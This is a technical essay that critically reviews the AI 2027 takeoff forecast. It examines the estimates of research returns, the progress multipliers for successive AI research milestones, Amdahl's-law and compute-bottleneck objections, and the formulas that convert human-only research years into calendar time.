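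Only the initial estimate of r, 1.4, comes directly from data on research effort and results, and those data were for image recognition. The adjustments raise r almost threefold and then lower it by a slightly larger factor. The final figure is close to 1.4 only because the adjustments nearly cancel out, and Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of 4 should be compared with Forethought's 1.7, which allows for a fixed supply of chips, because a human-only year is already defined with the supply of chips held fixed. Forethought's r is also 4 halfway through its adjustments, but that is before it allows for fixed chips. Forethought finally lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for progress it expects by 2030, before or around the time AI takes over the research.

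The two groups also measure ability differently. Forethought measures an improvement by the number of extra parallel researchers it would be worth, while Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it by how much it would speed up research. Doubling the number of researchers far less than doubles both the speed of research and the amount added to the research stock, so the difference cancels out and the values of r are comparable.

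Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and experimental compute. They also argued that even if r started higher, it would soon fall below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that these factors matter but expected r to stay well above 1.

### Cheaper AI or more capable AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their disagreement with Davidson about r comes mainly from how to count new abilities. There are two ways to measure ten years of progress in algorithms. One, which they call measuring "down", is to find how much less compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match the performance of a 2015 system. The other, measuring "up", is to find how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match the performance of a 2025 system.

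If old and new algorithms benefited equally from extra compute, the two methods would give the same answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that old algorithms often benefit much less, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not play as well as the best computer programs. If no amount of compute would let the old algorithm catch up, the improvement would be infinite when measured up, even if it were modest when measured down.

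Davidson's data mostly measure how much less compute newer algorithms need for old tasks, because researchers can easily run a new algorithm on an old task. Training an old algorithm with thousands of times more compute would be far more expensive and might never reach the target performance. The 2023 report for Open Philanthropy goes further and assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, so better software only reduces the amount required. The report lists this assumption as a limitation.

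Davidson does allow for new abilities by doubling r, from 1.4 to 2.8 in the table. Forethought gets the factor of two by comparing the benefit of training a model with twice the effective compute to that of running twice as many copies of the existing model. Small machine learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a factor of two is not enough.

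Kokotajlo and Lifland are probably right that measuring down misses something, but it doesn't follow that r is as high as 4. An algorithm that does what no older algorithm could do with any amount of compute may also take researchers a very long time to find. We can't infer from even an infinite saving in compute how many human-only years the next such algorithm would take. To justify a higher r, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have to show that research produces these breakthroughs often enough, and they offer only intuition for that in the forecast.

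Forethought also estimated r by counting only improvements that let a company run more copies of an equally capable AI, and got a value between 1 and 2. So the case for an r above 1, which would mean that AI-driven progress speeds up over time, doesn't depend entirely on how one counts new abilities.

The AI 2027 team has since moved to lower values. Lifland explained on AXRP that their newer model uses the ratio of how much research taste improves with each tenfold gain in software efficiency to how much the research stock has to grow to produce that gain. This ratio plays the same role as r. The team uses the history of AI since the early 2010s to estimate the required growth in research stock. For taste, it uses surveys of how much researchers differ and data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other tasks. With Lifland's median settings, the ratio is about 0.8, although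 it is above 1 in 38% of the simulations. The ratio leaves out improvements in coding, so it is somewhat narrower than the r of 2025.

These differences greatly change the gap from SAR to SIAR. Suppose that the stock at the SAR is 15 years and that a SIAR does research ten times as fast as an SAR, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The gap is then 12 human-only years if r is 4, 19 if it is 2.8, and 32 if it is 2, Davidson's guess in 2022. With Davidson's later figure of 1.2 it is 87 years, and with 0.8 it is about 250. Forethought's full range for r, from 3.6 down to 0.4, gives gaps from 13 to 4,700 years.

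## Estimating how much AI speeds up the research

A forecaster who estimates a gap at 19 or 87 human-only years still has to estimate how fast AI would do that work. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this speed with the progress multiplier, which they estimate at 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They based the 5 on a list of ways that fast coding could help, and the 25 mostly on small surveys of researchers. They got the other two numbers by extrapolating the survey results far beyond the human range.

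### What the multiplier compares

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare how fast the leading AI company would progress if it used AI to speed up its research as usual and if it were not allowed to. In both cases, the company starts with the same software and can increase its computing power by only about 1%. If it would need N weeks without AI to make as much progress as it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is N.

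The multiplier follows the same rules on AI use as a human-only year. If a new model writes better training data than the old one, the company may use that data under both conditions, so the multiplier doesn't change. But if the model invents a better way to produce training data, the multiplier goes up. In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland was unsure whether leaving the better data out of the multiplier was the right choice.

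The multiplier is meant to describe an AI system, whichever company owns it. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assume that every company has the staff and chips they project for OpenBrain, the fictional leader in their scenario, and vary only the AI. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by buying chips, because very fast AI researchers can make better use of extra chips than people can. Under this assumption, a multiplier of 25 doesn't measure the AI's work against that of the people a company actually employs.

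The multiplier and the gaps use slightly different baselines. A human-only gap is measured in years of work by a company whose staff and chips stay fixed at their level on the day it reaches the first milestone. The multiplier compares progress with AI to progress at a company without it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that company's staff and chips grow from one date to the next in line with past trends.

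Staff growth hardly matters in a fast takeoff. Staff numbers at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, staff would grow by 23 to 39% in the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect between the SAR and the SIAR. The resulting error is small compared with the uncertainty in the gap itself, which could be anywhere from 2.3 to 380 human-only years.

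In a slow takeoff the mismatch becomes serious. If the same step took five years, a staff that doubled every year would end up 32 times as large. A multiplier of 250 would then mean 250 times the enlarged team's pace, so dividing the years the original team would have needed by 250 would overestimate how long the step took.

### The estimate of 5 for a superhuman coder

An SC finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Allowing for the number of copies as well, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the coding part of research would go about 100 times as fast. The progress multiplier for the research as a whole would be only about 5, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

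They reached that figure by listing what a company could do differently if code cost it almost no time:

| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Having identical coders with the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

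Moving chips between projects has the largest effect. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the chips. If the company gave that team all the chips today, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because most of the chips would be idle or doing less important work while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder (SC), the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished, and the team could work nearly five times as fast.

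An SC would also waste less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. SCs could look for bugs beforehand, monitor every run, and stop each one once its result was clear.

The middles of these ranges multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 5 after considering factors the list omits. SCs could build better training environments and would help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure. But human thinking time might hold up the research sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, and the same method gives an implausibly high number for the SAR.

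The problem with the SAR estimate probably deserved a bigger adjustment. In interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for the SAR, researchers estimated both the total speedup and its parts. Their estimates of the parts multiplied to about 14, but their direct estimates of the total averaged about 5. One likely reason is that the parts overlap. For instance, a company that has already made an experiment smaller saves less compute by catching a bug in it. If the list for the SC overstates the total to a similar degree, the multiplier should be 2 or 3.

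### The estimate of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's multiplier in three ways, which gave 417, 26 and 24.

The estimate of 417 comes from extending the list they made for the SC. They added further compute savings, a gain of 2 to 8 times from having many more researchers think about which experiments to run, and a gain of 1.5 to 5 times from having better researchers. They then multiplied these by the SC's speedup of 5. They thought the result was too high and gave it little weight.

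To get the 26, they started with today's researchers and imagined turning them into SARs one step at a time. If everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast but the company had no more chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of their own working time. To estimate how much this would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland informally polled six AI safety researchers on how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of the current speed. Safety research usually needs less compute than work on the largest models, so they lowered the figure to 40%.

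Kokotajlo and Lifland then had to extend their estimate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. They assumed that every tenfold cut in compute multiplies speed by 0.4, so a thirtyfold cut multiplies it by 0.4^(log₁₀ 30). The forecast gives this as 0.22, but it is about 0.26. Researchers who are 30 times as fast would therefore get 30 × 0.26, or 7.8, times as much done, rather than the forecast's 7. Correcting this small mistake would raise the final estimate from 26 to about 29.

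The choice of 40% matters more. Keeping the poll's median of 60% would have given a speedup of 14 at this step and a final estimate of about 52. The lowest answer in the poll, 20%, would have given a speedup of 2.8 and a final estimate of about 10.

The extrapolation may also be optimistic. The same six researchers thought that ten times *more* compute would make them only 18% faster, and a Twitter poll with 185 responses had a median between 20% and 100% faster. In the small poll, a tenfold change in compute therefore mattered much more when compute was scarce. If that pattern continues, going from a tenth to a thirtieth would slow research more than the formula assumes. But AIs don't sleep, so over a whole day they are more than 30 times as fast as people. Lifland thought this justified raising the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo preferred to leave it, partly because raising it would mean extrapolating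 even further from the poll results.

The next step increases the number of researchers 30-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this only triples the pace of research, because more people can't make an experiment run faster. The extra researchers can still help by planning experiments more carefully, stopping them earlier and working on theory while they run.

The next step in the estimate is to make every researcher as good as the best one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. A real company would gain less, because it already has some excellent researchers.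 They assumed it would gain half as much on a logarithmic scale, which gives a speedup of the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

Finally, they reduced the total because SARs would mostly be copies of one another and might all miss the same things. They called the size of this reduction a wild guess, with a range from keeping about a quarter of the speed to keeping almost all of it. All the steps together give a 26-fold speedup, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

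The figure of 24 comes from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, apparently the interviews reported in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace of AI progress and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of AI progress came from growing compute, which the copies wouldn't speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 to adjust for having copies of the best researcher instead of the whole staff.

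Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the last two methods agreed so well, and settled on 25. But the estimates agree partly because both include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. They also agree because only the estimate of 26 includes a reduction of about half for copies with the same blind spots. This reduction was not applied to the estimate of 24, although the interviewees had imagined copies of a varied staff. Applying it would lower that estimate to about 12.

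Both methods estimate the speedup for one shared scenario, in which 30 copies of everybody work 30 times as fast. The step-by-step method gives 7 × 3, or 21, and the interviews give 10. With the arithmetic corrected in one estimate and the missing reduction added to the other, the same surveys support speedups from about 12 to 29, and the small number of respondents adds further uncertainty.

### The estimates of 250 and 2,000

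Past the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect faster AIs and more copies of them to add little, because the company would run short of compute for experiments. They attribute the further gains to better research taste, which helps even when the number of experiments is fixed because the company learns more from each one.

In their survey, taste accounted for a 3.25-fold gap between the best and median researchers. A SIAR is ahead of the best human by the square of that ratio, which is 10.6. They rounded this to 10 and multiplied the SAR's 25-fold speedup by it to get 250 for the SIAR. Using the full 6.25-fold gap, which includes engineering skill, would have given almost 1,000.

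Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the ASI is 1.25 jumps beyond the SIAR, where a jump is the distance from SAR to SIAR. Each jump raises the multiplier tenfold, so 1.25 jumps would raise it by a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, to about 4,400. They expected returns to have fallen by then, so they reduced the factor to eight, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

These numbers assume that taste can keep improving well beyond the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that differences between researchers show no sign of shrinking near the top, as they might if the best people were close to a limit. A much larger human population would probably include someone with better taste than anyone alive. They guess that taste alone could eventually improve research at least a thousandfold.

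The best living researcher is quite plausibly far from the limit, but it's less clear that another tenfold improvement in taste would make research ten times as fast. The survey compared people choosing among roughly the same experiments, and there may be no available experiment ten times as informative as those the best researchers already run. The estimate also squares the survey figure, which makes it sensitive to small changes in that figure. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised the estimate of the median-to-best ratio in taste from 3.7 to 4, based on a forthcoming test of AI research taste. Squaring 4 gives a gain of 16 from SAR to SIAR, compared with 10 in the original forecast.

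### Slow tasks and Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. If AI does 99% of a job instantly but can't speed up the last 1%, the job goes at most 100 times as fast. For a multiplier of 2,000, the part that AI can't speed up has to be less than 0.05% of the work.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman doubted that AI could speed up research so completely. Besides running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. Newman gave an example in which research consists of 200 activities, each taking at least 0.1% of the work. If AI were vastly better than people at most of them but no faster at ten, those ten would still take at least 1% of the original time, so research could become at most 100 times faster.

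Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. They argued that AI could more than double the pace of progress even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to a factor of 2 in that case, but researchers would need fewer experiments if an AI chose much better ones. Newman replied that this works if progress depends only on the choice of experiments and the speed of running them, but that real AI research has many parts that good choices can't make up for. Lifland agreed that this was a more sophisticated objection than the one the forecast had answered.

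Ryan Greenblatt thought Newman had misunderstood the milestones. An SAR can do the best human researcher's whole job, so it can't be hopeless at ten of the activities involved. Even if it were no better than people at those ten, it would still do them 30 times as fast, and the limit in Newman's example would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, mathematics would surely go at least 1,000 times as fast, however many activities it involved.

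Greenblatt argued that if some research skills are very hard to automate, people will take longer to build an SAR. That lengthens the human-only gap before the SAR, but it doesn't make the SAR slower once it exists. Someone who accepts the definition of an SAR and still expects a small multiplier needs a different reason, such as a shortage of compute. Newman largely agreed, which left only the objection that the gap was too short. A forecaster who lengthens the gap because an SAR has to be broad shouldn't also lower the SAR's multiplier for the same reason.

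Amdahl's law still applies to the SC, which by definition only has to be superhuman at coding. If researchers worked exactly as they do now, even instant coding would make research five times as fast only if coding took up 80% of their time. The estimate of 5 therefore depends on researchers changing how they work.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, has used a formula in which extra code partly makes up for a lack of other work. It multiplies the amount of code by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of researchers' time. If coding takes half the time and AI produces 100 times as much code, research output rises by 100^0.5, or tenfold. Amdahl's law, which doesn't let extra code replace other work, would allow at most a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5 falls between the two.

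### Can better researchers make up for scarce compute?

Greenblatt thought the important question was how far AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute. AI companies use a lot of compute for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went to experiments.

In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, progress approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they work.

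The height of the ceiling can be worked out with a standard economic formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 40% figure implies that labour has a weight of about 0.6 in research and compute about 0.4. With those weights and a fixed supply of compute, the largest possible speedups are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest speedup from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 39 times |
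| 0.9 | about 3,800 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If the elasticity were 0.5, even the SC's multiplier of 5 would be impossible. At 0.8, an SAR could reach 25, but no amount of speed or copying would raise the multiplier to 250. Increasing the elasticity from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the maximum multiplier almost a hundredfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth as if the elasticity were exactly 1.

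No one has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between these cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shares two authors with an earlier study that tried to estimate it from how four AI companies divided their spending between researchers and chips as prices changed. The study got about 2.6, far above 1, when it measured compute by the total number of operations, but approximately zero when it measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The results differ so much because the largest models have grown along with the supply of chips, so a company can have a thousand times more compute than before and still be unable to run any more full-size experiments.

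Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest ways to do better. A lab could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and see how much progress each made. This would be expensive, though varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers from people who run large experiments would be a big improvement on a poll of six safety researchers.

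Better taste could raise the ceiling, because it makes each experiment more valuable. Greenblatt guessed that the median employee of an AI company uses compute a tenth as effectively as the best. By the same extrapolation that Kokotajlo and Lifland use, an AI that surpassed the best human by twice that gap would use compute 100 times as effectively as the best human. Greenblatt thought this was plausible, though the naive extrapolation seemed aggressive to him. A gain that large would allow a bigger step from SAR to SIAR than the tenfold one in the forecast.

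Taste might not fix some shortages. Cunningham and colleagues point out that certain parts of the software have little room to improve. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed supply of chips might find them but be unable to benefit.

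The later model from the AI Futures Project includes compute for experiments as a separate input. As AI gets better at coding, further improvements in coding matter less, because the company runs short of compute. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually happen when improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate. In 2026 the AI Futures Project also began accounting for the training a company has to do before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

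### The slow corporation

It is hard to imagine a company whose researchers are 50 times as fast as people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining a company with much slower researchers first. They compare three companies that each get the same total amount of computing, equal to ten million advanced AI chips running for a year:

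| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everyone world-class |

NormalCorp is like a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has built 200,000 AI researchers who match the best human and work 50 times as fast. The table gives them 50 years because they experience that much working time in each calendar year. These figures are close to those for an SAR in AI 2027.

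SlowCorp's staff would have a vast amount of compute but only a week to decide how to use it. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp could match their progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so by the same reasoning AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster than NormalCorp has to explain either why SlowCorp wouldn't be only slightly slower than NormalCorp or why the two steps differ.

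Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several ways the steps could differ. Adding people to a large staff helps less than adding them to a small one, so they made AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times the size of NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's one-fifth the size. A week is also awkwardly short for people, who need time to get started and to switch between tasks. Finally, SlowCorp loses its best researchers, who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp mainly replaces its weaker ones.

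A more basic difference is that companies choose their mix of researchers and chips to suit current conditions. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this, because the compute available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful. But the models that researchers want to test have grown too. If progress depends on the number of nearly full-size experiments, that history is much weaker evidence about what happens when labour grows and compute doesn't.

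SlowCorp also has to use research methods that people developed for a company with far more labour per chip, which slows it down on top of its shortage of labour. AutomatedCorp has more labour, but it doesn't get a matching boost from using methods developed for a different mix of labour and chips. Part of SlowCorp's slowness therefore doesn't help predict AutomatedCorp's speed, so the argument for a tenfold speedup is weaker than the symmetry suggests.

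Greenblatt's guess of 20 is close to the forecast's 25 for an SAR, although Greenblatt had said in the discussion with Newman that the forecast's multipliers were too high. The disagreement may therefore be mainly about the multipliers of 250 and 2,000. The comparison between the three companies doesn't test those, because none of the companies has researchers better than the best human.

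## Converting human-only years into calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company that had just built a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would be 19 human-only years from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). An SAR speeds up research 25 times, so the step would take about nine months if the company worked at that speed throughout. An SIAR speeds up research 250 times, and at that speed the same work would take four weeks. The actual time would fall between these two figures, because the progress multiplier would rise as the company used each improved AI to work on the next improvement.

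Dividing a gap by the starting multiplier gives a time that is too long, because the multiplier rises during the gap. On AXRP, Lifland explained the method with a gap of about three years and a superhuman coder (SC) that makes research five times as fast, which gives three-fifths of a year. The same division turns the forecast's 4-year gap between SC and superhuman AI researcher (SAR) into 0.8 years, but allowing for the rise in the multiplier halves that figure.

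### The formula

Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially between the two multipliers, so the multiplier grows by the same percentage with every human-only year of work the company completes. That percentage is about 13% for the 19 human-only years between SAR and SIAR. Halfway through the work, the multiplier is 79, the geometric mean of 25 and 250.

Call the gap H, the multiplier at the start A and the multiplier at the end B. When the company has done a fraction x of the work, the multiplier is A × (B/A)^x. A small piece of the work, H dx human-only years, takes H dx divided by that multiplier in calendar time. Adding up all the pieces from x = 0 to x = 1 gives:

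Calendar time = H × (1/A − 1/B) / ln(B/A)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on how AI might speed up its own development, generalizes the same reasoning. The time needed to reach any level of ability is the sum of the times needed for each small gain, and each of those times is the gain's size divided by the speed of progress at that point.

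Dividing H by the calendar time gives the average speedup, which depends only on the two multipliers. These are the results for the three gaps in the forecast, the last of which ends at artificial superintelligence (ASI):

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average speedup | Calendar years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
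| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula gives 0.40 calendar years for the gap between SC and SAR, but it leaves out the 15% chance that the gap is zero. Including that chance lowers the median gap to 3.4 human-only years and the calendar time to 0.34 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the top of the calendar range between SAR and SIAR, which looks like a misprint. The top of their human-only range is 380 years, which the formula converts to about 6 calendar years (380 divided by 64). Their summary dates a SIAR to 2034 in the slow case, seven years after the SC, so they probably meant 5.6.

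The average speedup of 64 is much closer to 25 than to 250 because the company spends most of its time at the slow end. The first half of the 19 years of work takes 2.7 months, and the second half takes less than one month. The starting multiplier therefore affects the total time more than the final one. Doubling the SAR's multiplier from 25 to 50 would shorten the step from 0.30 years to 0.19, while doubling the SIAR's to 500 would shorten it only to 0.24. This helps the forecast because there is better evidence for the SAR's multiplier.

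### How much the interpolation matters

Kokotajlo and Lifland's published medians, 0.3 years between SAR and SIAR and 0.16 between SIAR and ASI, match a multiplier that rises exponentially with the amount of work done. "Exponential" could also mean that the multiplier grows by a fixed percentage each calendar month, which would give gaps of 0.19 and 0.11 years. Their description of the simulation as interpolating the speedup "over time" would fit this second reading.

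Neither version quite matches the rule used to estimate the later gaps, under which each doubling of research ability takes more human work than the last. Between SIAR and ASI the multiplier doubles three times, from 250 to 2,000. The rule divides the 95 human-only years into about 19 for the first doubling, 30 for the second and 46 for the third. Exponential interpolation gives each doubling about 32 years.

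The equal shares put too much of the work at the beginning, when research is slowest. Following the rule consistently would shorten the SAR-to-SIAR step from 0.30 years to 0.26 and the SIAR-to-ASI step from 0.16 to 0.13. A better interpolation would therefore make the forecast slightly faster, but this issue is much less important than other concerns about the forecast's speed.

### Why a longer gap can take less time

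A gap between milestones takes less calendar time than the one before it only if the average speedup grows by a larger factor than the human-only gap. The human-only gap between SAR and SIAR is 4.75 times as long as the one between SC and SAR, but the average speedup is 6.4 times as high, so that step takes less calendar time. The human-only gap between SIAR and ASI is five times as long as the one between SAR and SIAR, but the average speedup is more than nine times as high, so that step takes even less.

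Nothing guarantees that it will. Suppose the human-only gaps are the same but AI research runs into bottlenecks, and the multiplier only doubles from one milestone to the next:

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average speedup | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 10 | 7 | 0.6 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 10 to 20 | 14 | 1.4 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 20 to 40 | 28 | 3.4 |

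The whole takeoff now takes more than five years instead of less than one, and each step takes longer than the last. Every AI in this example still speeds up research greatly, and the last one makes it 40 times as fast as it would be with people alone. But each step takes five times as much work as the one before, while the speed of research only doubles.

Smaller changes can also reverse the order. The surveys behind the SAR's multiplier could support a figure as low as 12. If it were 12, and the multiplier still rose tenfold by the SIAR and a further eightfold by the ASI, the three steps would take 0.53, 0.62 and 0.33 years. Progress would seem to slow slightly after the SAR before speeding up.

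Progress accelerates even more steeply in the AI 2027 scenario than in the forecast. In the scenario's main ending, the SC arrives in March 2027, the SAR in August, the SIAR in November and ASI in December, so the steps take five months, three months and one month. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecast after fixing these dates, and their median for ASI ended up four months later than the scenario's date. To cover the 95 human-only years between the SIAR and ASI in one month, AI would have to speed up research more than 1,100-fold on average, about twice as much as in the forecast.

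### Doubling times and r

Milestones are unevenly spaced, so comparing the gaps between them is a clumsy way to tell whether progress is speeding up. It is easier to look at how long the multiplier takes to double.

If the multiplier is proportional to the research stock raised to the power r, it doubles whenever the stock grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). When r is 2, that factor is about 1.41, so a stock of 10 human-only years has to grow to 14.1, which takes 4.1 years of human work. Doubling the multiplier again means growing the stock from 14.1 to 20, which takes another 5.9 years of human work. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.

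Meanwhile, the AI doing the work has become twice as fast. The calendar time for each doubling is therefore the time for the previous one multiplied by 2^(1/r) and divided by 2:

Ratio of successive doubling times = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although AI is still getting better and research is still getting faster.

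Progress accelerates if the multiplier grows by a larger factor than the research stock. This happens in both steps of Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, where r is 2.8 between SAR and SIAR and 1.56 between SIAR and ASI. In the example where the multiplier only doubles at each milestone, the stock grows by a larger factor than the multiplier in both steps, and r is about 0.85 and then 0.5.

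An r above 1 doesn't guarantee that each gap will be shorter than the one before, because one gap may contain many more doublings than another. If ASI were ten doublings beyond a SIAR instead of three, the last step could take the longest even though each doubling was quicker than the one before.

The acceleration is also less certain than the medians suggest. The simulation varies the human-only gaps but always uses the same multipliers, so a long gap amounts to a low r. For the step from SAR to SIAR, r falls below 1 if the stock has to grow more than tenfold. Given the ranges that Kokotajlo and Lifland published, this should happen in about one simulation in eight. For the step from SIAR to ASI, the threshold is eightfold growth, and about a third of simulations should exceed it. In these simulations, research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, which contributes to the forecast's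 slow tail.

If r stays above 1, the model implies that AI research becomes infinitely fast in a finite time, which is absurd. With an r of 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first took two months, they would all be over in less than seven. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a model like this can still describe part of the path well, just as exponential growth describes a population until it runs out of room.

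The paper also separates two reasons why doubling times might shrink. Progress comes in rounds, in which one AI helps build a better one, and each round might take less time or bring a bigger improvement. If every round took three months, doubling times could still shrink toward zero as the improvements got larger, but AI could never become infinitely capable by a particular date, because only a finite number of rounds would fit before then. The smooth formula doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Under that formula, the three doublings from SIAR to ASI take about 33, 17 and 8 days, which may be less time than a company needs to train a new model.

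### When dividing is the wrong thing to do

Dividing the gap by the multiplier works because both describe the same stage of research, so diminishing returns affect the calculation only once, through the length of the gap.

Lifland made a mistake on this point in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the other half of AI 2027's forecasting. The paper used two models to estimate when the first SC would arrive. One extended the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The other started from the date when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to develop the abilities those tasks don't test. Both allowed for AI speeding up research before the SC arrived.

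The model that added up missing abilities expressed the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's median was 6 months for learning to work without automatic feedback and 3 months for handling large codebases. These months are a different unit from human-only months. A human-only month is a fixed amount of work, whereas a month at the 2024 rate is a fixed amount of progress. As ideas run out, the same amount of progress takes more work.

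Lifland and Jurkovic then applied the multiplier to the software half of that progress. With compute growing as before, a multiplier of 5 would make AI progress (5 + 1)/2 = 3 times as fast as in 2024. This would be right if people without AI could have kept up the 2024 pace of software progress indefinitely. On AXRP, Lifland described the mistake as assuming that if AI makes researchers twice as fast, software must improve twice as fast.

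To see why that's wrong, suppose the research stock is 10 human-only years and software efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of the stock. AI makes research twice as fast and never gets any better than that. Here is how long the next three doublings of efficiency take:

| Doubling of efficiency | Stock at the end | Human-only years | Calendar years at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
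| Second | 20 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Third | 28.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Total | | 18.3 | 9.1 |

When AI doubles the speed of research, three software doublings take 9.1 years. Halving the 4.1 years that people alone need for the first doubling, and assuming that each later doubling takes just as long, would give only 6.2 years. That estimate is too low because the problems get harder. By the third doubling they are twice as hard, so researchers with AI improve software no faster than researchers without it did at the start, even though they still work twice as fast as people alone would on the same problems.

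A real company would also be hiring, which can keep software growing steadily even as ideas get harder to find, but the assumption still fails. Suppose a growing staff increases the research stock by 20% a year, and AI then permanently doubles the amount of research the staff gets done. The stock grows faster for a while, but it gradually approaches twice the size it would otherwise have had, and its growth falls back to 20% a year. The company ends up almost four years ahead of where it would have been without AI. Software keeps improving faster than it would have without AI only if the multiplier keeps rising.

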